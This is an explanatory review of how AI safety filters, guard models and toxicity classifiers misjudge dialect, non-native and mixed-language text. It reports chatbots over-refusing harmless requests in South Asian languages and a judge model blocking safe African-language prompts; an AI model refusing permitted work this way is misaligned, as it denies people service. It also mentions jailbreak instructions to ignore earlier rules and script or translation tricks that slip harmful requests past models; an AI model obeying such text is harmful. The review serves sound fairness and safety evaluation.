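In a held-out test, average perplexity ranged from about 68 to 143 for AAE continuations and from 16 to 56 for standard English ones. These figures probably overstate the effect of dialect, because the standard English versions were Google Gemini's rewrites of people's tweets, and machine-written text tends to have low perplexity. People wrote all the tweets in Yang's test, and the AAE versions still had nearly three times the perplexity of the standard English ones.

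### Social class on television

Few text collections record the social class of the people who wrote or spoke the words. Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024), in *Classist Tools*, got around this by using fictional speakers. They collected 95,000 lines from 19 television shows and films, labelled each title by the class and race of its main characters, and calculated the perplexity of every line of at least five tokens. For shows set in the United States, the averages were:

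| Class of main characters | Black characters | White characters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 329 | 275 |
| Low to middle | Not reported | 343 |
| Middle | Not reported | 229 |
| Middle to upper | 260 | 206 |
| Upper | Not reported | 302 |

Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that lower status leads to higher perplexity. Most of the table fits, but lines from upper-class white characters scored higher than those from lower-class white characters. Only one American show in the collection is labelled upper-class, the comedy *Arrested Development*. The figure for better-off Black characters likewise comes from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* alone. With so few shows in each group, differences between scriptwriters could easily explain the differences between classes. Perplexity also varied widely within each class. Lines from lower-class shows averaged 295 under the model Mistral, with a standard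 deviation of 690. The scores also depended on the model used. Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral, gave every class a higher average, with 416 for lower-class shows.

### How dialect drops out of the training data

More than 30 million people speak African American English (AAE), but it is scarce in the text that models learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a range of 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets (about one in 14,000 to one in 560). The figures come from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which ran a dialect classifier over 12 public collections of training text. The share was even lower, 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value that served as a baseline.

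The exact shares are unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers to check a sample, and they found features of AAE in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had selected. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The classifier may also have missed genuine AAE, so the shares could be too high or too low.

In C4, a widely used collection of web text, the speakers judged that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the documents with AAE features. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents classified as AAE shared substantial passages with hip hop lyrics. Even the genuine examples may not help a model much with ordinary messages, because someone asking a chatbot about a phone bill probably doesn't write the way people write lyrics.

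Filtering worsens the shortage of African American English (AAE) in training text. The developers of C4 removed pages containing any word on a list of banned terms. Counts from Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as AAE. They also tested 16 automated filters that developers use to select training text, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the English associated with white Americans.

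The banned-word list and the toxicity filters remove text they flag as harmful or offensive. Others select English text or writing that resembles a chosen standard of quality. One measures perplexity with a model trained on Wikipedia, so it is an anomaly-based filter for documents instead of prompts. But a formal standard doesn't always count against AAE. Two of the three filters that did not favour the white variety used Wikipedia as their example of good writing.

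The results suggest a feedback loop. Filters remove AAE from the training data, and the resulting model gives AAE low probability. If developers use that model to choose the next training documents, they will tend to remove AAE again. If they use it to screen prompts, it will flag AAE writers more often. Any calibration sample drawn from the prompts that passed will then contain less AAE than the original traffic.

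GPT-2, the model behind NVIDIA's perplexity test, probably had the same shortage of AAE in its training data. OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of that data, has AAE in about 0.03% of documents. The wide gap in the Phi-3 models also fits the idea that heavy curation widens the gap, but Phi-3 differs from Llama in many other ways. Testing the loop properly would require training otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text. Yang trained no models, so the experiments in *The Dialect Tax* cannot show when in training the gap arises.

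### From a perplexity gap to a false positive rate

None of these studies ran a safety filter on the paired texts and counted the flags. That count can't be worked out from the averages, because a filter acts only on the highest scores. Llama 3.1's average of 17.5 for AAE problems is far below NVIDIA's threshold of 1,845.65. That threshold applies to a different model, but most AAE problems would probably still pass. The inequality would appear among the few messages that score near the threshold.

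The size of this effect can be estimated with an assumption. Suppose that the natural logarithm of perplexity follows a normal distribution in each group, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average for AAE is 0.56 higher. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the standard English average, the false positive rates are

standard English: 1 − Φ(z)

AAE: 1 − Φ(z − 0.56)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A false positive rate of 1% on standard English requires a z of 2.33. The same threshold is only 1.77 standard deviations above the AAE average, so it flags 3.9% of harmless AAE messages. The table repeats the calculation for the rates that Jain and colleagues and NVIDIA reported on their harmless prompts, treating those prompts as standard English.

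| Standard English flagged | AAE flagged | Ratio | Extra flags per 10,000 AAE messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 16.6% | 2.6 | 1,030 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.9 | 287 |
| 0.04% | 0.26% | 6.5 | 22 |

Flagging only more extreme scores means that almost no one is wrongly flagged, but it makes the remaining errors more unequal. The normal distribution thins out faster and faster towards its end, so the same shift in scores has a larger relative effect there. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would rank the last filter as the worst of the three, even though it does AAE writers by far the least harm. Reporting both numbers avoids that mistake.

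The result depends heavily on how much perplexity varies within each group. A threshold that flagged 1% of standard English would flag about 11% of AAE if the standard deviation of log perplexity were 0.5, but 2.5% if it were 1.5. The averages and standard deviations for the television scripts imply a value of about 1.2 to 1.5 for single lines, if their perplexities are roughly log-normal. Longer messages should vary less because each score averages over more tokens.

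The dialect shift is also uncertain. The ratio for tweets, 2.89, corresponds to a shift of 1.06 nats, which would raise the rate from 1% to about 10% if the standard deviation is 1. Casual messages may therefore be at greater risk than carefully written ones.

Windowed filters could multiply the difference. For the earlier 100-token message, a shift of 0.56 standard deviations would raise the chance of a flag from 0.5% to 2.2% per window and from 4.9% to about 20% for the whole message.

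Dialect can make a chatbot itself less likely to refuse. Haq and Saldías gave two models prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The probability of a refusal fell almost to zero when a phrase in AAE or Singapore English introduced the prompt, but rose when the user said in standard English that he was Black. The researchers wrote only one introduction in each dialect, so other wording might have a different effect. Still, a perplexity filter may flag a dialect message that the safety-trained chatbot behind it would answer.

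### Writing that is too predictable

Software for detecting AI-written essays often treats low perplexity as suspicious, because language models tend to produce probable words. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven such detectors on 91 human-written practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. They then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and simplify that of the American ones.

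| Essays | Wrongly flagged as AI-written | After ChatGPT changed the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American eighth-graders | 5.2% | 56.7% |

All seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and those essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. The TOEFL essays and the comparison essays differed in the writers' age and the task as well as in first language. The vocabulary experiment is better evidence because it started from the same essays and still changed the error rates. Liang and colleagues also found lower perplexity in the abstracts of machine learning papers by authors based in non-English-speaking countries, even after accounting for the papers' review scores.

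Turnitin, which sells an AI detector, disputed how widely the result applied. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. This may reassure teachers marking long essays, but it is less reassuring for people running a chatbot filter, because many chatbot messages are only a sentence or two.

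Another objection, from *Style as a Confound* (2026), is that high detector scores for non-native academic writing may reflect the subject, the field's conventions or the author's habits. The paper therefore compares original and edited versions of the same text, which holds the author and content constant.

The direction of the effect also depends on the language. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable (they had higher average entropy) than essays by native speakers, the opposite of the English result. This may be because Czech has many grammatical endings, which give learners more ways to write an improbable form.

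A jailbreak filter that flags high perplexity should be less likely to flag writing like the TOEFL essays. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a downward shift of 0.56 would cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.2%. But people prepare for a language exam by practising safe vocabulary and correct grammar, and they may be much less careful with a chatbot. Simple words lower perplexity, while spelling mistakes, literal translations and words from another language can raise it. The same filter could therefore pass a cautious learner and flag a hurried one.

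Predictable writing can also trigger false positives in NVIDIA's length test, which divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags scores above 89.79. A harmless prompt with a length of 2,000 and a perplexity of 30 would score about 67 and pass. If a non-native writer's plainer wording reduced the perplexity to 17, the score would rise to about 118 and the test would flag the prompt. An AAE version with a perplexity of 52 would score about 38 and pass.

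## What happens to non-English and mixed-language text?

A filter can fail people who write in languages other than English by flagging their harmless messages (over-flagging) or by letting harmful messages through (under-protection). Of the anomaly-based filters described earlier, one flagged nearly all harmless Swahili samples and another passed every harmful prompt in Bengali. Which error occurs depends on the filter, the script and often a program that guesses the language before the filter runs.

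### How software guesses a language

A common method of language identification uses character n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring characters. If an underscore stands for a space, the three-character runs in "the cat" are "the", "he_", "e_c", "_ca" and "cat". The developer counts how often each run appears in sample texts from every language. The program then gives a new message a score for each language L:

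score(L) = ln P(L) + ln P(g₁ | L) + ln P(g₂ | L) + … + ln P(gₘ | L)

P(L) reflects how common the developer expects the language to be, and g₁ to gₘ are the runs in the message. The language with the highest score becomes the label, even if another language scores almost as high. Neural identifiers replace the counts with learned features, but most still return only one language.

Short messages go wrong because they contain so few runs. Suppose that each run in an English message adds 0.4 nats on average to English's lead over its closest rival, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the runs are independent, the rival wins with probability

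Φ( −0.4m / (1.5√m) )

which is about 23% for a message of 8 runs and 5% for one of 40. These inputs are made up, but F5's identifier is likewise much less accurate on very short messages. Dialect and phonetic spelling remove some of the runs that distinguish English. If they halve the average contribution to 0.2 nats, the error rates in the example rise to 35% and 20%.

Romanised text lacks the most useful clue to its language, its usual script. Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, narrows the choice to a few languages, while Latin letters leave hundreds. Romanised Hindi also has no standard spelling. A developer who collected Hindi samples only in Devanagari will have no counts for it.

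No single language label is right for code-switched text, which mixes languages. A Hindi speaker might naturally write "Kal meeting hai, can you come?" to mention tomorrow's meeting and ask a colleague to attend. A language identifier will probably label this English because most of its letters belong to English words, but a few more Hindi words could change the label to Hindi.

Blodgett and O'Connor found in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) that language identifiers recognised tweets associated with African American users as English less often than tweets associated with white users. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky argued in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification* (2017) that dialect and code-switching made identifiers systematically miss minority speakers, and they built a model to handle both.

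A single language label can be unreliable, as recordings from South African soap operas suggest. In *Semi-supervised acoustic model training for five-lingual code-switched ASR*, Biswas, Yılmaz and colleagues (2019) had 23,290 utterances in unknown languages. They ran each one through four speech recognisers, which paired English with isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sesotho or Setswana, and took the label from the most confident recogniser. A separate recogniser that covered all five languages classed 14,080 of the same utterances as mixed. If it was right, a single-language label would have been wrong for 60% of them.

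Retraining the recognisers also changed the labels. When Biswas, de Wet and colleagues (2020) relabelled the utterances in *Semi-supervised acoustic and language model training for English-isiZulu code-switched speech recognition*, the number labelled English–Setswana rose from 128 to 6,381, and the number labelled English–Sesotho fell by more than half. Some recordings contained languages outside the five, but every utterance still received one of the four labels. In a separate English–isiZulu test, the recognisers correctly identified the language of the first word after a switch only 77% to 82% of the time. Recognising speech is harder than reading typed text, so a text identifier should do better.

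### What a wrong label does

A wrong label does no harm by itself. The damage comes from whatever the service uses the label to choose.

| The label chooses | Possible over-flagging | Possible under-protection |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | A harmless message gets a threshold that is too strict for its language | An attack gets a threshold that is too loose |
| A harm classifier | The classifier mistakes an ordinary foreign word for abuse | The classifier does not recognise the harmful words |
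| Whether to refuse | The service rejects a message in a language it supports | An attack in an unsupported language gets a supported label and reaches a filter that cannot read it |

Suppose an operator sets a perplexity threshold of 1,000 for English and 3,000 for romanised Hindi, because ordinary Hindi messages score higher. The filter passes a harmless Hindi message with a perplexity of 2,000 if the language identifier labels it correctly, but flags it if the identifier labels it English. An English suffix attack with the same perplexity would get through if the identifier labelled it Hindi.

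Choosing the wrong classifier can cause odder mistakes. A list of violent English words might match the first word of "Die Kinder sind da", which is German for "The children are here". When the label itself triggers the refusal, the user may be able to fix the error with a longer message.

### Why surprise peaks where languages meet

A mixed-language message can also trigger a perplexity filter that uses no language label. An English speaker who has written "I left my" will probably continue with "keys", "phone" or another English noun, and a language model divides most of its probability among such words. A bilingual speaker might continue with "llaves", Spanish for "keys". The model assigns that word very little probability, although the Spanish words after it may be easy to predict.

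Biswas and colleagues measured this effect in 2019 with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. On English–isiZulu dialogue, perplexity was 3,292 for the first word after a language switch and 358 for other words, a difference of about 2.2 nats of surprise. Roughly one word in four came right after a switch, which raised perplexity over the whole test set to 602, 68% higher than for the other words alone. Yang's average gap implies a similar increase for AAE, 75%, though the two figures come from very different models.

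The imbalance in the training text contributed to the high scores. According to Biswas and colleagues, the English–isiZulu model learned from 471 million words of English newspaper text and 3.2 million of isiZulu, as well as the soap opera transcripts. Most pairs of English words in that text had another English word after them. Adding automatic transcripts of more soap opera dialogue reduced perplexity at the switches only slightly, to 3,160.

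The effect also depended on the direction of the switch:

| Language pair | Switching from English | Switching into English | No switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–isiZulu | 3,835 | 2,865 | 358 |
| English–isiXhosa | 6,550 | 3,786 | 459 |
| English–Sesotho | 209 | 4,059 | 121 |
| English–Setswana | 317 | 3,798 | 160 |

A single isiZulu or isiXhosa word often expresses what takes several words in English, so both languages have large vocabularies in which most words are rare. The Sesotho and Setswana transcripts used far fewer different words, so a switch into either language was much easier to predict than a switch back into English.

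A combined model for all five languages had a perplexity of 6,708 at English–isiZulu switches, about twice the bilingual model's, because it had to allow for switches that the bilingual model ruled out. A filter for a worldwide service has the same problem, since its developers cannot know in advance which two languages a user will mix.

Windowed filters are the most likely to react to a switch between languages. With the 2019 figures, one switch in a ten-word window raises the window's perplexity by about 25%, and four switches multiply it by 2.4. One switch in a 40-word message scored as a whole raises perplexity by only 6%. People who switch several times in a sentence are therefore at more risk of being flagged than people who write one sentence in each language.

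A modern neural model should show a smaller jump. It can use the whole message, so an early switch makes a later one less surprising, and its training text probably includes some mixed-language web text. But the cause of the jump remains as long as most sentences in the training text stay in one language. NVIDIA's warning about non-English text suggests that GPT-2, at least, still has difficulty with other languages.

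### Five systems in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) is the best recent comparison of false positives and false negatives across languages. It tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models on HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, two sets of short test sentences that native-speaking experts wrote or validated. None of the five systems is anomaly-based. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which sells software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, so they have an interest in showing that other methods fall short.

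The harmless sentences are designed to resemble hate speech. Some quote abuse in order to condemn it, some negate a hateful statement and some use profanity for emphasis. The hateful sentences, which Sabadin and colleagues call implicit hate, contain no slurs, profanity or open insults, so a system cannot catch them by looking for offensive words. The first table gives the percentage of harmless sentences that each system flagged. Its middle column covers Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French and Polish.

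| Over-flagging (%) | English | Eight other languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 | 13.6–41.5 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 | 39.1–61.8 | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3 | 40.0–49.9 | 43.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2 | 23.0–31.1 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 | 58.9–65.4 | 69.0 | 56.7 |

The second gives the percentage of implicit hate that each one missed.

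| Under-protection (%) | English | Eight other languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 60.7 | 54.3–85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1 | 18.6–54.3 | 51.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15.0 | 19.3–42.1 | 49.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 8.6 | 9.3–24.3 | 63.4 | 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 0.7 | 1.4–5.7 | 15.9 | 40.0 |

These rates would be extremely high for ordinary messages, which rarely resemble hate speech. The guard models were also used outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. The differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves.

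In the first table, the keyword list never flags Hindi speakers, but only because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and the test sentences are in Latin letters. It matches nothing, so it also misses every hateful sentence. All three guard models flagged harmless text least often in romanised Hindi, and they also missed the most hate there. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of that hate, so some software can read romanised Hindi.

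A low false positive rate in a given language can be misleading. The system may be distinguishing harmless text from harmful text, or it may hardly respond to the language at all. A keyword list passes unfamiliar text, whereas an anomaly-based filter can wrongly flag it. An operator who runs both could find that the keyword list passes a romanised message that the anomaly-based filter flags.

Sabadin and colleagues separated these possibilities by measuring the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure doesn't depend on a threshold, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The keyword list has no scores, so they averaged its accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. They did the same for individual native speakers who had labelled the sentences.

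The toxicity classifier scored between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on the language, while the native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably below the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, so those systems did well only against a low standard.

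A single threshold can also affect languages differently. The classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, it flagged more harmless text in Portuguese and missed more hate in French. Separate thresholds might even out the errors, but they would not make the classifier better at distinguishing hateful text from harmless text.

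Larger guard models scored higher on average, but not in every language. Across nine of the languages, the mean score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. The Arabic score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and the romanised Hindi score stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard scored the same as the large Qwen3Guard in these two languages, even though its training data included both languages. Individual native speakers reached 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi.

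### How large a gap can chance produce?

When many languages are compared, one will always come out worst, even if the filter treats them all alike. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases. The average gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates was 9.2 percentage points. With 400 cases per language, it was still 4.6 points.

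A simple approximation gives the same answers. If p is the true error rate and n is the number of cases per language, the expected gap for ten languages is

3.08 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

because the highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution are 3.08 standard deviations apart on average. For a filter that flags 1% of harmless messages, even 1,000 messages per language would give an expected gap of about 1 point. A report could therefore show a false positive rate of 0.5% in one language and 1.5% in another without any real difference between them.

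Resampling the data, the usual way to put an uncertainty range around the gap, doesn't solve this. The range is supposed to contain the true gap in 95% of trials. In the simulations, it never did when the true gap was zero, and it did in only 64% to 76% of trials when the true gap was 10 points. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see what gap chance alone would produce. They kept sentences made from the same template together because such sentences tend to succeed or fail together.

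| System | Over-flagging gap (points) | Expected by chance | Missed-hate gap (points) | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 9.9, without Hindi | 11.6 | 57.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

For the two larger guard models, the gap between languages in over-flagging is no greater than chance would produce, but the gap in missed hate is about three times as large. The small model is similar if we exclude Hindi, which it flagged unusually rarely. These models are unequal mostly in how well they protect speakers of different languages from hate.

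This weakens Sabadin and colleagues' conclusion that PolyGuard silences Arabic most and, apart from romanised Hindi, protects it least. The claim about protection is well supported, since the gap in missed hate remains larger than chance would explain when Hindi is excluded. But PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic sentences, only a few points more than for German and Polish, and their test gives no reason to think the difference is real.

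Comparing a filter's error rates across languages takes many test cases. If most languages have a 10% error rate, a test needs about 200 cases per language to detect one with a 20% rate, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% rate. Both figures assume independent cases and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harmless and harmful text each need this many cases, so a test with plenty of attacks but few ordinary messages can reveal under-protection and still miss over-flagging.

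### Ukrainian and Surzhyk

Surzhyk is a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian that many people in Ukraine speak. It is a good test of a filter because its speakers normally mix the languages rather than switching occasionally. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, included it in a test of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that looks for fraud, bullying and other harms. Tuteliq supplied free access to the service and engaged the company that funded the study, but Tuzhykov reports that Tuteliq had no editorial control.

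The 2,332 test messages included many harmless ones, such as a bank's genuine warning or a friendly bet, that closely resembled harmful ones. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Text | False positive rate (%) | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3 (0.7–2.4) | 88.6 (86.1–90.7) |
| Ukrainian | 4.3 (2.1–8.7) | 92.6 (87.8–95.6) |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 0.8 (0.1–4.6) | 94.1 (88.3–97.1) |
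| Surzhyk | 0.0 (0.0–7.6) | 97.9 (89.1–99.6) |
| Ukrainian mixed with Russian | 0.0 (0.0–8.4) | 95.2 (84.2–98.7) |
| Ukrainian mixed with English | 2.3 (0.4–12.1) | 100.0 (91.6–100.0) |
| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 0.0 (0.0–8.6) | 97.6 (87.7–99.6) |

Detection was at least as high in every Ukrainian and mixed group as in English, so there is no sign of under-protection. The service wrongly flagged original Ukrainian text more than three times as often as English, but the intervals overlap slightly, so the evidence on over-flagging is less clear. All seven errors came from harmless messages created for Tuzhykov's test by making small edits to harmful ones. The translated Ukrainian messages did not show the same increase, which suggests those particular edits may be the cause rather than the language.

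The false positive rate of zero for Surzhyk is encouraging, but it rests on fewer than 50 harmless messages, and the true rate could still be 7%. Language models also wrote every message in the test. Machine-written Surzhyk may be tidier than what people type, which could make it easier for a filter to handle. Tuzhykov found a hint of this problem in English, where detection fell to 68% on messages from a model that had written only a small part of the set.

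### Refusals in South Asian languages

Chatbots can refuse harmless requests even without a separate filter. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, in 12 South Asian languages. The models had to label each request as one to refuse, comply with or abstain from in one format, and simply answered in the other.

When the models had to choose a label, they refused between 50% and 56% of harmless requests, depending on the language. In free text, they refused between 0% and 5.5%. The instruction to consider refusing evidently caused most of the over-refusal, and the choice among these 12 languages made little difference. The free-text test had only ten harmless requests per language, so its small differences between languages mean very little. These figures are averages across models, whose individual refusal rates in the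 labelled format ranged from about 4% to 90% or more.

Script affected the models' compliance more than language did. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri surrounded harmless tasks with typical jailbreak instructions, such as a demand to ignore earlier rules. The models complied with 75.5% of these requests in native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in a mixture of the two. For someone who normally types Urdu or Odia in Latin letters, the drop is better understood as lost service, because the tasks were harmless and the jailbreak instructions were no more dangerous in another script. The paper counts compliance as a successful jailbreak, so romanised text looks safer by its measure.

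Some of the drop may come from badly formatted answers to romanised text rather than from caution, because the scoring program counted those answers as abstentions. The drop in compliance also varied widely, from 59 percentage points for Cohere's Command-A to almost nothing for Sarvam, a model built for Indian languages.

Models can also answer an openly harmful request in one script but refuse it in another, which leaves users of the first script less protected. In an example from Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, several models answered a request for bomb-making instructions in Odia script but often refused it in Latin letters. In free text, the 12 models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of harmful requests. These tests compare South Asian languages with one another, not with English, so they do not show how much worse off speakers of these languages are than English speakers.

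### Refusals and failures in African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Each scenario included both safe and unsafe requests. In a Swahili example about fake refugee charities, one user asks how to register a charity legally and another asks for a fraudulent fundraising email. Both requests are about the same subject, so a guard model has to tell them apart by what the user wants to do.

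Guard models made different errors on the same prompts. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss unsafe requests, which leaves speakers under-protected, while most of the others tended to over-flag safe ones. The large commercial chat models made both errors much less often. An operator who switches guard models could therefore replace one error with the other without improving the service overall. Sabadin and colleagues cite earlier accounts of both problems on platforms in the Global South.

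Azime and colleagues found the clearest sign of over-flagging by accident, while testing several models as judges of other models' answers. Some judges returned no verdict, either because a safeguard blocked it or because the request failed for another reason. Claude Fable 5 returned no verdict for 3.4% of safe prompts in English and 10.8% in African languages. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers retried every failure up to three times to rule out technical faults. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on any of 823 safe prompts in either set, so the disparity is avoidable, at least on these prompts.

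Under-protection seems milder in some general-purpose models. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open models in ten languages by government AI safety institutes and other official bodies. Human reviewers rated answers as acceptable if they were relevant and did not enable harm. Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of those in English, and protection was weakest against jailbreaks. The difference was much larger in a 2023 experiment that Sabadin and colleagues describe, in which translating unsafe prompts into less widely supported languages raised the rate of successful attacks from under 1% to 79%.

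Refusal rates can also miss the most basic problem, that the model writes the language poorly. Azime and colleagues found many answers in African languages that were incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language, which they call "incidental non-assistance". Such an answer to a harmful request can look like a refusal and make the model seem safer than it is. Users who make harmless requests get no useful help, even though no filter has flagged anything. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 74 out of 100 for language quality in English and 8 in the African languages.

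## Do toxicity classifiers penalise dialect because it is unusual?

The evidence suggests that toxicity classifiers mostly don't penalise dialect because it is unusual. They wrongly flag African American English (AAE) much more often than standard American English, but the main cause seems to be their training examples and labels. In the most careful test so far, random typing errors moved harmless prompts as far from standard English, by one measure, as dialect did, but a filter with a strong dialect bias hardly reacted to the typos.

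*How AI Fails* takes the opposite view. It reports that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave an average toxicity score of 0.28 to 10,000 tweets in AAE and 0.15 to 10,000 in standard English. The paper attributes the gap to dialect features being uncommon in the training text, so that the model links them with other uncommon things it has learned to detect, such as profanity. If this is right, years of research on toxicity classifiers would also be evidence about anomaly-based filters. But the paper does not test the explanation, and it assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

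### How a word comes to signal abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced a related bias to the training data. Early versions of their toxicity classifier at Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The classifier had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

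Those two figures determine how strongly the word signals toxicity:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. In the training set, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). "Atheist" was rarer, appearing in 0.09% of toxic comments and 0.10% of all comments. By the same formula, about 9% of the comments containing it were toxic, no more than average.

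The formula shows why bias against a word need not depend on how rare the word is. If "gay" had been ten times rarer in both toxic comments and comments overall, the formula would still give 58%. A perplexity filter doesn't use toxicity labels, so it would be more likely to react to "atheist", the rarer word, than to "gay".

Rarity does matter to a classifier in one way. When a word has few harmless examples, nothing in training corrects a false association. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I hate all" followed by an identity term, and added up how far the false positive rate for each term, FPRₜ, was from the overall rate:

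disparity = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The new passages reduced this disparity by 29%, with almost no effect on performance on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages increased the disparity by 5%, so the benefit came from the words in the new passages rather than their number.

### The labels on African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with dialect. They examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used a model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE). This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one. They also trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives on tweets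 not used in training.

| Training data | Wrong label | AAE | English associated with white users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on the English associated with white users (87.5%), even though it wrongly classed 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive. This is possible only if at least 88% of the AAE tweets in the test were labelled offensive. A classifier that calls almost everything in AAE offensive will agree with most of those labels, so an audit that reported only accuracy would have made the classifier seem to work better for AAE speakers.

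AAE was overrepresented in that collection, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). The collection's creators had searched Twitter for terms from a crowdsourced list of hate speech, and AAE speakers used some of those terms often. The classifier was therefore trained on plenty of AAE, but mostly in tweets that crowdworkers had labelled offensive.

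Sap and colleagues also tested whether the labels depended on what the raters knew. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could be offensive to anyone. For AAE tweets, 42.5% of answers were "yes" when the crowdworkers saw only the text. That fell to 33.1% when they also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Their answers changed even though the text, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same.

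Unfamiliarity may still have played a part, because three quarters of the workers described themselves as white and some may have mistaken an unfamiliar phrase for an insult. But this is the workers' unfamiliarity, which the classifier learns from their labels. It can learn prejudice in the same way. Sabadin and colleagues cite a later study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

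Toxicity classifiers can penalise dialect even when its wording is barely unusual. Sap and colleagues ran two sentences through Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity service. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. Both sentences consist of common words, and a perplexity filter with a normal threshold would probably pass both.

### A classifier that ignores unfamiliar words

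Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They ran each classifier on tweets by users whose language a statistical model associated with Black or white Americans, drawing 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group. For some of the labels, the table gives the average share of tweets that received each one.

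| Collection | Label | Black-associated tweets | White-associated tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
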